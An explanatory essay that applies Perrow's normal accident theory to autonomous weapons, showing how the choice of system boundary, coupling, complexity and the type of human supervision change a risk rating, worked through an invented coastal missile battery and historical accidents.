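# Choosing the system boundary when classifying autonomous weapons for accident risk

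## What the accident-risk chart measures, and the three units it can be applied to

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents even when the people who run them are careful. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He rated a technology by how far its parts can affect each other in unforeseen ways and how quickly trouble in one part causes trouble in the next. Analysts of military technology have since applied the theory to autonomous weapons, which attack targets that no person has individually chosen. The rating could apply to a missile battery, to the national network that finds targets for it, or to that network together with the enemy's forces, and there is no reason to expect the same score for all three.

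### The two axes

The horizontal axis of Perrow's accident-risk chart runs from linear to complex interactions. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not plan and cannot readily see. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A fault halfway down the line will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so one broken heat exchanger upsets both stages and operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Other signs of complexity are parts that are close together but belong to different processes, feedback loops, controls that interfere with one another, and instruments that give only indirect readings.

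A system with thousands of parts still counts as linear if people can see and follow how the parts affect each other. A complex system can also have mostly linear interactions. According to an Ohio University *Book Review* of the 1984 volume, the systems most prone to this kind of trouble have perhaps 90 per cent linear interactions, while safer ones have 99 per cent.

The vertical axis is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly forces the next, leaving little time, slack or substitutes to stop a failure from spreading. The process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Any spare capacity must be designed in beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise.

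Each corner of the chart has a civilian example:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | A dam: engineers understand the failure, but cannot isolate it | A nuclear plant: failures combine obscurely and spread fast |
| Loose coupling | A post office: faults are plain and the mail can wait | A university: surprises are common, but a substitute can teach the class and a dean can reverse a decision |

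Perrow expected system accidents in the corner of the chart where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. A system accident, or normal accident, is caused by several failures interacting unexpectedly, rather than by one part failing in a foreseeable way. He reasoned that every part of every system fails sometimes. In a complex system, two small failures can interact and produce readings that make no sense to the people in charge, who at first try to solve the wrong problem. They would discover their mistake if they had time, but in a tightly coupled system the disturbance spreads before anyone understands it.

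Better management does not easily solve this problem. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only the top of the organisation can see the whole system and respond at once. But complexity calls for local control, because the operator next to the equipment is often the only person who can work out what a strange combination of small faults means. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. High reliability theorists, a rival school, have more confidence in training and in learning from experience.

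Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started but moved no water, because staff had closed two valves for a check two days earlier and not reopened them. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to release it and stuck open. A control-room light showed the valve as closed because, as Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the light registered only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. All of this took thirteen seconds. Cooling water was now escaping without the operators' knowledge. They had no gauge for the water level over the core, and according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*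 from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, they took a high level in another vessel to mean that the core was covered. To keep that vessel from overfilling, they cut back the emergency cooling, and the core partly melted. Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and judged that the staff would have handled any one of them easily if it had occurred by itself. A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow replied that they had to decide about the water before anyone could know which decision was wrong.

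The chart measures how open a system is to one type of accident, not how often such accidents happen or how many people they kill. "Normal" here means built in, and system accidents are rare. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Accidents, Normal*, but Perrow did not class it as a system accident because the people responsible had made large and avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) excluded the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima on similar grounds. He defined a normal accident there as one where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the failures interact and cascade anyway. Even Three Mile Island fits this demanding definition awkwardly, because the company's staff did not appear to have tried very hard, according to the encyclopedia entry. Perrow claimed that an accident would have happened eventually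 even if they had.

### Levels, and how the boundary changes the result

Perrow divided a system into four levels. At a nuclear plant, a valve is a part, and a steam generator, which is a collection of parts doing one job, is a unit. The secondary cooling circuit, with its steam generator, pumps and pipes, is a subsystem. The plant is the system, and it may have one or two dozen subsystems. An event that disrupts only a part or a unit is an incident, even if the staff have to shut the plant down. An event that disrupts a subsystem or the whole system is an accident.

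Most failures stay at the lower levels. US nuclear plants sent the regulator roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and according to the *Book Review*, Perrow classed about 90 per cent of them as incidents. The rest were accidents, and he thought 5 or 10 per cent of those were system accidents, which works out at 15 to 30 a year.

These counts depend on the system boundary, the line between what an analysis treats as part of the system and what it treats as environment. The same physical failure can be an incident under one boundary and an accident under another. If a steam generator fails and nothing else does, someone analysing the whole plant will call it an incident. Someone analysing only the secondary cooling circuit will call it an accident, because one of the main divisions of that system is out of action. For someone analysing a regional power grid, even the loss of an entire reactor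 may be an incident, as long as other stations make up the supply.

The place on the chart can also change with the choice of system, as an example in Perrow's 1981 article shows. Perrow observed that a disturbance inside a nuclear plant quickly reaches the plant's other parts, but the plant may be only loosely tied to the rest of its industry. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo urging a warning to all plants with this equipment, but it passed between offices and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. So a reactor is tightly coupled if the plant is the system, while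 the industry is loosely coupled, and in this case the loose coupling did harm because it delayed the warning.

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argued that the analysis always depends on the chosen definition of the system, and that an analyst may be able to define the system so that a normal accident did or did not take place. They counted this among the reasons the theory does not seem open to disproof, though they still wanted people to teach it and designers to use it. Because a weapon's score depends on the chosen boundary, nobody can check the score unless the boundary is stated.

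### Autonomous weapons and the people who control them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the wording in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Governments have not settled on a definition, and the Pentagon's own is still in dispute, as Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

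How much a person can do about a mistake depends on the type of control, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three types. In semi-autonomous operation, often called having a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for a human to approve the next one. In supervised operation, the machine continues on its own while a human "on the loop" watches and can halt it. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch and step in while the machine is working. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous under the definition above because it needs no further human action to fire.

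Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a failing autonomous system can do before a human corrects it. It grows with the weapon's power, its speed of attack, its ammunition supply, the area it can reach, and the time between the start of the failure and the correction. Supervision helps only if that time is short. Scharre's comparison is a self-driving car moving through dense traffic at highway speed, where the steering wheel gives an inattentive person behind it an illusion of control. A human in the loop can stop a second error but may not prevent the first, because the fault may become visible only once the weapon has hit the wrong target.

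Military planning is moving along this scale. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes an expected change from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. In the terms used here, that is a change from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Under the doctrine, AI is also expected to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the interval between detecting something and firing at it.

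### Three candidates for "the system"

That cycle involves a whole sensor-to-shooter network, which consists of the sensors, data links, software, people and weapons through which one force turns a detection into an attack. The radar may belong to one service and the missile to another, with several computers and headquarters in between.

The smallest unit a rater might put on the chart is therefore one weapon, with its software and operator. The next is one side's whole sensor-to-shooter network. The largest is the two-sided system, in which the automated forces of two adversaries are analysed as one because each reacts to the other. Perrow does not choose between these units. In his encyclopedia entry, he names "weapon systems" among the technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled, without saying where a weapon system ends. His chart has a separate entry for military early warning,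 which is already a network.

UNIDIR deliberately left the first two possibilities open, arguing that at least some autonomous weapons would probably either be complex and tightly coupled themselves or sit inside broader systems that are. The distinction matters a good deal for a rating, because a simple weapon could belong to a dangerous network. The paper's chart of possible causes of failure also extends beyond one's own side. Alongside coding errors and poor training, it lists jamming and false signals from an adversary, as well as "flash war", meaning inadvertent interactions between opposing systems. The term is modelled on the flash crash in US share prices on 6 May 2010.

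### An invented example: the coastal battery

Applying all three units to the same weapon makes them easier to compare. The example here is a hypothetical coastal battery with 16 missiles, and all its figures are invented. In automatic mode, the battery selects targets itself and launches one missile every 5 seconds. A supervising operator needs 20 seconds to notice a wrong engagement and stop it.

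Suppose the battery mistakes a friendly ship for an enemy and the operator's 20 seconds begin with the first launch. The battery fires missiles at 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and a fifth is due just as the operator reaches the switch. If the operator is away, the battery fires its last missile after 75 seconds. In semi-autonomous mode it would wait for approval before each launch, and an operator who recognised the first mistake could limit the loss to one missile.

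These figures help rate coupling because they compare how fast the weapon and the person act. They give almost no information about interactive complexity, which depends on how the battery identifies a ship, where its data come from and who else is reacting to its launches. Later sections rate the battery within each of the three boundaries.

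## Deciding what lies inside the system

Anyone rating the coastal battery must first decide what else to include in the system. It could include the radar station that sends the battery targets, the headquarters above it, the crew that services it and the ships it watches. People choose where the boundary goes, so they can't find it by inspecting the equipment. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) describes all systems as abstractions that observers impose, with boundaries they can draw and redraw to suit their immediate goal. An accident rating is meant to help prevent a particular loss, so it makes sense to identify that loss before drawing the boundary.

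### From a loss to a boundary

The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the loss.
2. Trace back from it to every component, person and organisation that could cause it or stop it.
3. Keep those whose effect arrives before a human could intervene, along with the people who would do the intervening.
4. Treat the rest as environment, and write down why.

Leveson defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, and she lets the system's stakeholders define the loss, which might be deaths, wrecked equipment, a failed mission or a nuclear war. Their choice shapes the rest of the analysis. If the battery's owners most fear hitting a friendly or civilian ship, the rater will study how the battery identifies ships. If they instead most fear letting an invasion fleet through, the rater will look at jamming and spare missiles, and will treat a safety catch that protects friendly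 ships as a possible cause of failure.

Perrow's book offers a checklist of six kinds of component for the tracing back: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. The checklist appears in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's page of extracts from the later edition.

Step three compares how long a fault takes to contribute to the loss with how long people need to notice the fault, understand it, and act, including the time before the action takes effect. The table applies this comparison to the battery, using invented timings throughout and defining the loss as "a missile hits a friendly or civilian ship".

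| Candidate | Part in the loss | Timing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery's recognition software | Takes a friendly ship for an enemy | Next launch within 5 seconds | Inside |
| Operator at the stop switch | Halts a wrong engagement | Needs 20 seconds | Inside, as the person who intervenes |
| Navy radar station along the coast | Sends a false position | Battery acts on it within 2 seconds | Inside, though another service owns it |
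| Crew that services the battery's receiver | Leaves a setting wrong | Weeks may pass, but nothing reveals the error before a launch | Inside |
| Contractor that delivers generator fuel | A late delivery cuts power to the identification equipment | A gauge gives 6 hours' warning | Environment: staff can find fuel or shut the battery down |

A hurried rater would get the service crew's entry wrong by assuming that a setting someone misadjusted weeks ago left plenty of time for correction. The time available for intervention starts when somebody could notice the fault, because nobody can correct an error they can't see. At Three Mile Island, for example, the closed valves went unnoticed for two days.

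Fuel still counts in the rating when the fuel contractor is placed in the environment. Perrow kept the environment on his checklist, observing that it gives even the most linear system at least one source of complex interactions because it acts on many parts at once. A storm, for example, could blind both the battery's radar and the operator's camera. The rater should record each excluded item as a condition the system must cope with, along with the reason for excluding it. If somebody later removes the fuel gauge, the reason for excluding the contractor no longer holds, and the contractor moves inside the system boundary.

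### Other tests of membership

A more obvious criterion than response time is common ownership or command, which makes the system whatever one organisation owns or one commander can give orders to. A rater can find this boundary from an organisation chart in an afternoon, and everyone inside it answers to somebody who can order a repair. But an organisation chart is a poor guide to how faults spread. The US missile defence system joined ship-based sensors, early-warning radars, command software and interceptors, many of which had separate histories. Each element had its own active safety programme. According to Leveson, joining them created risks that traditional methods of hazard analysis could not handle, and a boundary around each programme would have left those risks out of every analysis.

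Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) offers a different test, which is to include the conditions behind a loss over which the designer has some control. The designer of a chemical plant can prevent a gas release but cannot choose the wind, so the wind lies outside the system. It still enters the analysis, because Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in the environment. With this test, analysts spend their effort on things that somebody can change. But the boundary depends on who counts as the designer. A missile's manufacturer controls the missile, while a defence ministry also controls the radar contracts, the training and the rules for opening fire. Leveson's 2019 essay uses "control" broadly enough to cover regulation, insurance, law and organisational culture, so a government using her test could draw a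 much wider boundary than an engineer would.

The criterion of managerial independence comes from Mark Maier, a systems engineer who in 1998 tried to distinguish a system of systems from a system that is merely large. He required that each part be able to do useful work on its own, and that its managers actually acquire it separately and keep running it for its own purposes. One of his examples was an integrated air defence network. By this test the navy's radar station and the battery are separate systems that together form a system of systems, because the navy budgets for the station and schedules its upgrades separately. This matters because the navy may change the radar's software without asking the battery's engineers.

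Leveson argues that every system consists of other systems, so "systems of systems" need no separate category. In her view, they require no concepts or approaches beyond those that any system requires. She seems to be right for an accident rating, because a false position reaches the battery in 2 seconds whoever manages the radar. Maier's distinction matters more when somebody has to get the fault fixed and nobody has authority over both the radar and the battery.

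The response-time test is useful because it matches what the vertical axis of the accident-risk chart measures. *Book Review* explains that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly "on the scale of human thinking times". But the test takes more work than the others, because somebody has to measure the times, and they change with the mode of operation. In semi-autonomous mode the battery waits for approval, so a false position from the navy's radar should no longer produce a launch before a human can step in. However, if the person giving approval has only that radar's picture to go by, the approval adds a delay but no chance of correction, and the radar station stays inside the system.

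### An enemy radar that triggers a launch

The tests disagree most clearly about equipment that belongs to the other side. Suppose the battery has a self-defence rule. When a warship's fire-control radar, which guides missiles to a target, locks on to the battery, the software searches along the direction of the signal and fires at the first large ship it finds, with the first launch 4 seconds after the lock-on. An enemy crew locks on during a routine test while a ferry is crossing in front of the warship. The battery fires at the ferry and, as in the earlier example, launches four missiles before the operator can stop it.

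The enemy radar is outside the system if the boundary is set by common command or by designer control, though designer control puts the rule that turns a signal into a launch inside. The radar is an independent system by Maier's criteria, and it would be odd to call the radar and the battery a system of systems, since they do not work together. Only the response-time test puts the radar inside, because the radar's effect arrives long before the operator can respond.

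A designer-control analysis would be adequate for this accident. The analyst would list "a hostile radar may lock on at any time" as a worst-case condition and conclude that the battery must never fire on direction alone, which would protect the ferry without requiring anyone to study the enemy. The sea can also be treated as a condition. Taken literally, the response-time test would place a wave that returns a false echo inside the system, but waves behave the same way whatever the battery does, so the rater loses little by leaving them outside it.

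If, however, the enemy crew locked on because the battery had just raised its launchers, the battery partly caused the lock-on. A rater then cannot record the lock-on as a fixed condition, because its frequency depends on how the battery behaves. This is the strongest reason to prefer the response-time test where opponents are involved, and it eventually leads to treating both forces as one system.

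Official definitions give a military service little basis for arguing that enemy action is not an accident. A 2012 Pentagon directive quoted by UNIDIR lists jamming, decoys, spoofing (false signals) and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of failure in an autonomous weapon. Leveson's definition of an accident also does not distinguish between inadvertent and intentional causes.

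### Collisions and eco-system accidents

Some of the accidents Perrow studied had causes on both sides of an ownership boundary. In what he called noncollision course collisions, ships that are about to pass each other safely instead turn and collide. These made up most of the ship-to-ship collisions he studied, according to Wallace and Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents*.

One example is the collision between the US Coast Guard cutter *Cuyahoga* and the freighter *Santa Cruz II*, which were approaching each other at night on parallel courses. The cutter's lookouts saw three lights and understood correctly that the freighter was coming towards them. They did not tell the captain, because they knew he had seen it. But the captain, who was short-sighted, had made out only two lights and took the freighter for a small fishing boat heading the same way as the cutter. He turned to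 port to pass it, straight into the freighter's path, and eleven people died.

In this account only the cutter turned. A rater could treat the freighter as part of the environment, a ship on a steady course, and still explain the collision by the gap between what the lookouts knew and what the captain believed. When both ships turn, the rater has to include both in the system, because each crew is responding to a mistaken picture of the other. An analysis of only one ship would find some reasonable decisions by its crew but could not explain why the other ship turned.

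Perrow's "eco-system accidents" extend the system further, to a part of nature that nobody had thought was connected to it. He attributed them to an "unanticipated expansion of system boundaries". At Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, Texaco was drilling for oil in water three to six feet deep, above a salt mine owned by the Diamond Crystal Company. The drill broke into the mine, and the lake drained through the hole in seven hours, taking the rig, several barges, a tug and sixty-five acres of a public garden with it. The canal to the Gulf of Mexico ran backwards, but nobody died. Wallace and Briggle report that each company then blamed the other. With the boundary at the edge of its own property, each could describe the event as damage done by an outsider. The interaction between drill, lake and mine is visible only when the boundary includes all three.

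Another of Perrow's cases seems at first to count against the response-time test. The US Army made nerve gas at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, ten miles from Denver. To dispose of contaminated water, it dug a well two miles deep and pumped the water down under high pressure. Six weeks later the area had its first earthquake in eighty-one years, followed by minor tremors almost daily. People suspected the well within a year, but the army denied that it could be the cause and kept pumping. The earthquakes stopped about two years after the army stopped pumping.

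The rock counts as tightly coupled, and so belongs inside the system, because it slipped long before people could have corrected the fault. The first earthquake came after six weeks, whereas the time people needed for a correction included the months before anyone suspected the well, the period of denial, and another two years for the pressure to ease. A fixed limit of seconds or minutes, which might seem natural for weapons, would have excluded the rock.

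For Perrow, harm outside a site was not enough to widen the system boundary. He classed the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State and the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy as component failure accidents, even though both poisoned neighbouring communities, because the companies knew how dangerous the substances were. An eco-system accident requires a link that people did not expect and often cannot easily trace, even after the damage is done.

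### Whether a movable boundary fits any accident

Critics can use these cases against the theory. If the boundary may expand after the event to include a lake or a layer of rock, an analyst could classify almost anything as a system accident by widening the boundary until enough surprises fall inside. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins complained that ill-defined concepts leave serious ambiguity about what the theory covers, and that it applies to only a very small category of accidents. Both complaints can be true, because a vague theory can be applied narrowly by its author and very broadly by someone else. Silvast and Kelman later applied the charge of ambiguity to the choice of boundary itself.

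The usual safeguard against choosing a boundary to suit the result is to fix it before scoring and tie it to a stated loss. Whether that is enough depends on which parts of the classification are open to judgement, and applying the rule to some disputed labels can help show this.

Setting a separate boundary for each loss works well on a case in Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*. Dioxins contaminated an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, and the sociologist Lee Clarke studied how public and private organisations responded. Perrow called the contamination a simple component failure. The organisations then fought over the cause, the responsibility and the clean-up, and their entanglement led to a cascade of further failures. Perrow concluded that a system accident can occur in an organisational "field" as well as in a single organisation. The contamination and the botched response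 are separate losses with different boundaries, so one can be classified as a component failure and the other as a system accident without contradiction.

Chernobyl is harder to classify. Perrow did not count it as a normal accident, but *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems* presents it as one. Agreeing that the plant is the system and the release of radiation is the loss would not settle the dispute, which is over whether gross error disqualifies an accident from being normal. The essay also compares Chernobyl with a case that involves "the design of most technology". A boundary that wide makes it difficult to tell an accident from a side effect, and the essay concedes that "side-effect" would be the more accurate word.

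*Perrow's \`System Accidents'*, a short commentary on an air crash, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. This creates another difficulty, which moving the outer boundary can't remove. If the link between the navy's radar and the battery garbles a position, one rater may see two sound components interacting badly, which suggests a system accident, while another may see a single broken component, the link. So the rater has to set both the list of parts and the system boundary in advance.

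The rule does make individual ratings open to correction. Suppose a rater places the fuel contractor in the battery's environment, recording the date and the reason, and a late delivery then leads to the loss of a ship before anyone can react. The rater was wrong, and the written record prevents anyone from quietly moving the contractor inside the system afterwards and claiming that the theory predicted the loss. Some such errors are unavoidable. A boundary drawn for Texaco's rig before the drilling might well have left out the mine. The theory as a whole remains about as hard to disprove as before, because it predicts that system accidents will be rare but gives no rate, so a battery that never has one is consistent with any position on the chart.

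The rule also leaves people free to choose the loss, and that choice determines the answer. An armed service that wants a reassuring score can name a loss that involves few outsiders. Honest specialists have the same problem in a milder form. Perrow's working definition of an expert was someone who solves problems faster and better than others but is more likely to pose the wrong problem. A missile engineer, for example, will tend to draw the boundary around the missile alone. A reasonable precaution is for somebody outside the programme to name the loss, and for two raters to draw the boundary separately and explain any differences before either scores anything.

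The response-time test needs another safeguard because it can bias the score. A rater who includes only things that act faster than people can respond will find that the system is fast, so part of the verdict "tightly coupled" comes from the selection. Perrow's other signs of coupling, such as a fixed order of steps and a lack of substitutes, help because speed does not determine them. The rater can also score the battery again with common command as the boundary. If the battery moves from the tight half of the chart to the loose half, whoever uses the rating should see both results and a list of what falls inside only one of the boundaries.

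## Scoring a single weapon

The smallest boundary includes one weapon, its software and its operator. For the coastal battery, these are its own radar and receiver, the recognition software, the launcher and 16 missiles, the generator, and an operator with a camera, a screen and a stop switch. The navy's radar station is outside this boundary, although the response-time test would include it, and the rater assumes that the station's data may be wrong at any time. A score for this unit describes what a manufacturer delivers and a crew learns to run, so a buyer would probably ask for it first.

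### Questions an assessor can answer

Perrow's indicators describe whole industries in general terms. To apply them to a weapon, an assessor needs questions they can answer by reading a wiring diagram, running a timed trial or talking to the crew. The table lists seven, with invented answers for the battery in automatic mode.

| Axis | Indicator | Question | Answer for the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
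| Complexity | Shared components | Which single parts do several others depend on? | The generator powers the radar, the software and the operator's screen |
| Complexity | Hidden feedback | Can the weapon's own actions change what its sensors or operator detect? | Smoke from a launch blocks the camera for 15 seconds |
| Complexity | Indirect readings | Does the operator see the target, or a conclusion the software has drawn? | The screen shows the word "hostile", not the radar echo |
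| Coupling | Delay tolerance | What goes wrong if the next step waits a minute? | Nothing in the battery, but a real enemy might fire first |
| Coupling | Fixed sequence | Can the crew change the order of the steps? | No |
| Coupling | Substitutes | If a part fails, can something else do its job at once? | The camera can replace the radar, for one ship in daylight |
| Coupling | Spare time | How does the time to the next irreversible step compare with the time a person needs to stop it? | 5 seconds against 20, so there is none to spare |

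Shared components include assumptions that would not appear on a parts list. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The testers knew about the date line but had not found out how it would affect the software. An assessor should therefore identify the assumptions built into every part, including those about the date, the time and the map.

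Indirect readings can matter even when every instrument works. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains that the ship's Aegis combat system supplied correct altitudes but did not display their rate of change. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the crew had to subtract readings from different moments in their heads or on scratch pads. Other explanations for the mistake include a computer that gave the airliner's track number to a different aircraft.

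The same questions apply to safety devices as to everything else. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. If the battery's stop switch also cut the power to its radar, a crew that used the switch would lose track of the ship they were trying to protect.

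The battery is loosely coupled by some measures and tightly coupled by others. The battery itself tolerates delay very well, because a missile can sit in its tube for years, whereas a chemical reaction cannot pause. The time pressure comes from the enemy and from the automatic mode that the owners chose. Spare time deserves the most weight here because nobody can undo a launch.

Assessors will not be able to answer every question. If they cannot find out whether a weapon has hidden feedback, they should record this uncertainty as a sign of complexity, because the complexity axis measures what designers and operators cannot readily see. A timed trial will usually answer questions about coupling.

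### Attempts to measure the axes

Answers like these support a judgement but do not produce a numerical score. Hopkins complained that normal accident theory has no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling, and at least two researchers have tried to supply some.

Frederick Wolf tested the theory on oil refineries and chemical plants in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). His 2000 dissertation had treated a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes linking them, and the points where pipes meet and staff monitor flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity, which represented the largest number of states the plant could be in. This number grows very fast. For example, ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 possible combinations. According to *Operationalizing normal accident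 theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005), Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

This supports the theory, because Wolf compared the scores with accidents. But a release of gas is not necessarily a system accident, because a corroded pipe can cause a release without any surprising interaction. Complicated refineries also tend to have more equipment that can leak, so unless the comparison corrects for size, the count could rise with complexity even if Perrow were wrong. The index also cannot be applied to a weapon, because it depends on knowledge of refinery processes.

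Later work on refineries suggests that an assessor should also consider the resources available to run and maintain the weapon. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and identified resource availability as an organisational factor associated with coupling. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which studied a sample with the same description, controlled for complexity and coupling and still found a statistically significant relationship between resources and accidental releases. Money can buy spare parts, extra staff and time for maintenance, so a weapon's slack may depend on next year's budget. If the battery's 20-second response assumes a rested operator and the service later cuts the crew from three to one, the coupling score is out of date even though no equipment has changed.

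Sammarco, an electrical engineer who worked on mine safety for the US government, wanted a measure that designers could use before anyone had written the software. He drew a system's requirements as a graph, with a point for each variable and arrows showing which variables affect which. He counted 13 attributes in Perrow's theory and thought such a graph could show three of them: how interconnected the parts are, how many parts depend on a common source, and how many inputs control a given part. He proposed 15 measures of these three attributes.

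To test the measures, Sammarco asked 32 volunteers at his institute to operate a simulated lighting system for an office. Each volunteer carried out three tasks in a more complex and a less complex version, and after each one rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was on a scale from 1 to 5. Sammarco discarded four people's answers because their ratings were almost uniformly high and did not match what observers saw. In the first task, the median rating for predictability was 2.42 for the more complex version and 4.38 for the less complex one. Five of the 15 measures met his statistical threshold for a connection with the ratings, and the strongest was a count of independent paths through the graph.

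That count, known as cyclomatic complexity, equals the number of arrows minus the number of boxes, plus two, for a graph with one starting point and one end point. Suppose the battery's radar feeds the recognition software, which feeds the launch control, which fires the missile. This chain has four boxes and three arrows, so the count is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, a single path. Now suppose the radar also aims the launcher directly and guides the missile in flight, and each launch switches the radar to a different search pattern. The same four boxes now have six arrows between them, so the count is 4. The radar now sends information to three places instead of one, so a radar fault will appear as three separate problems.

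The exercise is useful for comparing two designs of the same weapon, one of the uses Sammarco intended. It is much weaker evidence about accidents, because his volunteers, most of whom had technical jobs, reported how confusing a lighting system felt in a setting where nobody could be hurt. He did not claim that the values predict outcomes, and he did not know whether the five measures would work on another system. All three attributes he measured belong to the complexity axis, so an assessor still has to judge coupling by other means.

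### How far two assessors could disagree

Two assessors who agree on the loss, the boundary and the seven questions could still get different counts from the graph. If the second assessor draws the recognition software as three boxes instead of one, and finds six arrows where the first drew two, the count for the same battery rises from 4 to 6. The same difficulty arises when listing the parts, and a shared diagram largely removes it.

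Disagreements about what counts as complex or tight are harder to resolve, because they occur even among specialists who know a system well. High reliability researchers studied US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers as examples of complex, tightly coupled systems that rarely have accidents. Both they and Dulac and colleagues had read Perrow, but Dulac and colleagues replied that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled, which puts them in the opposite corner of his chart. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing.

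Part of the dispute is about whether to rate the hazard itself or the system after people have made it safer. For the battery, one assessor might rate the launch sequence alone, while another gives credit for a rule that ships must stay ten miles offshore during tests. The rating also depends on when the system is observed. Dulac and colleagues point out that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when safety did not have to compete with the speed of operations. A battery that appears to have slack on a test range may have none in a war, so assessors should state the conditions each score assumes.

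The axes may not be independent either. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling produces interactive complexity, because a change in one part quickly alters many others. An assessor who agrees will place a fast weapon further right on the chart as well as higher.

Two careful people scoring the battery in automatic mode are unlikely to differ much on coupling, because anyone can time a launch. But they could easily place it on opposite sides of the midpoint for complexity. Recording their answers to each question is more useful than averaging their scores, because it lets readers see which judgement caused the difference.

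### Damage potential

Scharre's damage potential measures the size of the harm, which neither axis does. For a weapon that fires at regular intervals, the first step in estimating it is to count the wrong launches. If the weapon has M missiles and launches one every t seconds until a person stops it after T seconds, the number of wrong launches is T divided by t, rounded up, or M if M is smaller.

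With T = 20 and t = 5, the battery makes 20 ÷ 5 = 4 wrong launches. Changing one condition at a time shows which of them matter:

| Battery | Wrong launches |
|---|---|
| 16 missiles, operator needs 20 seconds | 4 |
| 32 missiles, operator needs 20 seconds | 4 |
| 2 missiles, operator needs 20 seconds | 2 |
| 16 missiles, operator needs 60 seconds | 12 |
| 16 missiles, one launch per second, operator needs 20 seconds | 16 |
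| 16 missiles, nobody supervising | 16 |
| 32 missiles, nobody supervising | 32 |
| Semi-autonomous mode, operator recognises the mistake after approving one launch | 1 |

Magazine size determines the number of launches in an accident only if no operator stops the battery before it runs out. The standard battery empties its magazine 75 seconds after the first launch, so an operator who intervenes later than that cannot prevent any of the launches.

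The result depends heavily on the 20 seconds, and people may need much longer when they do not understand what they see. Scharre cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The pilots recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they kept misreading the aircraft's behaviour until they had stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. At Three Mile Island, the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open relief valve. An assessor should measure how long the operator takes with unfamiliar faults as well as rehearsed ones, and calculate the damage for the slow cases too.

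Range changes what the missiles can hit, but not the number of launches. Doubling the battery's range quadruples the area of sea it covers and, if shipping is evenly spread, the number of ships at risk. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has already chosen. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one radar, but the Harpy has far more opportunity to find a wrong one, and the crew may be unable to recall it. Longer flights can reduce the damage if the crew can abort a missile in the air. If the battery's missiles took 60 seconds to reach their target and the operator's switch destroyed them in flight, all four wrong launches could end without a hit.

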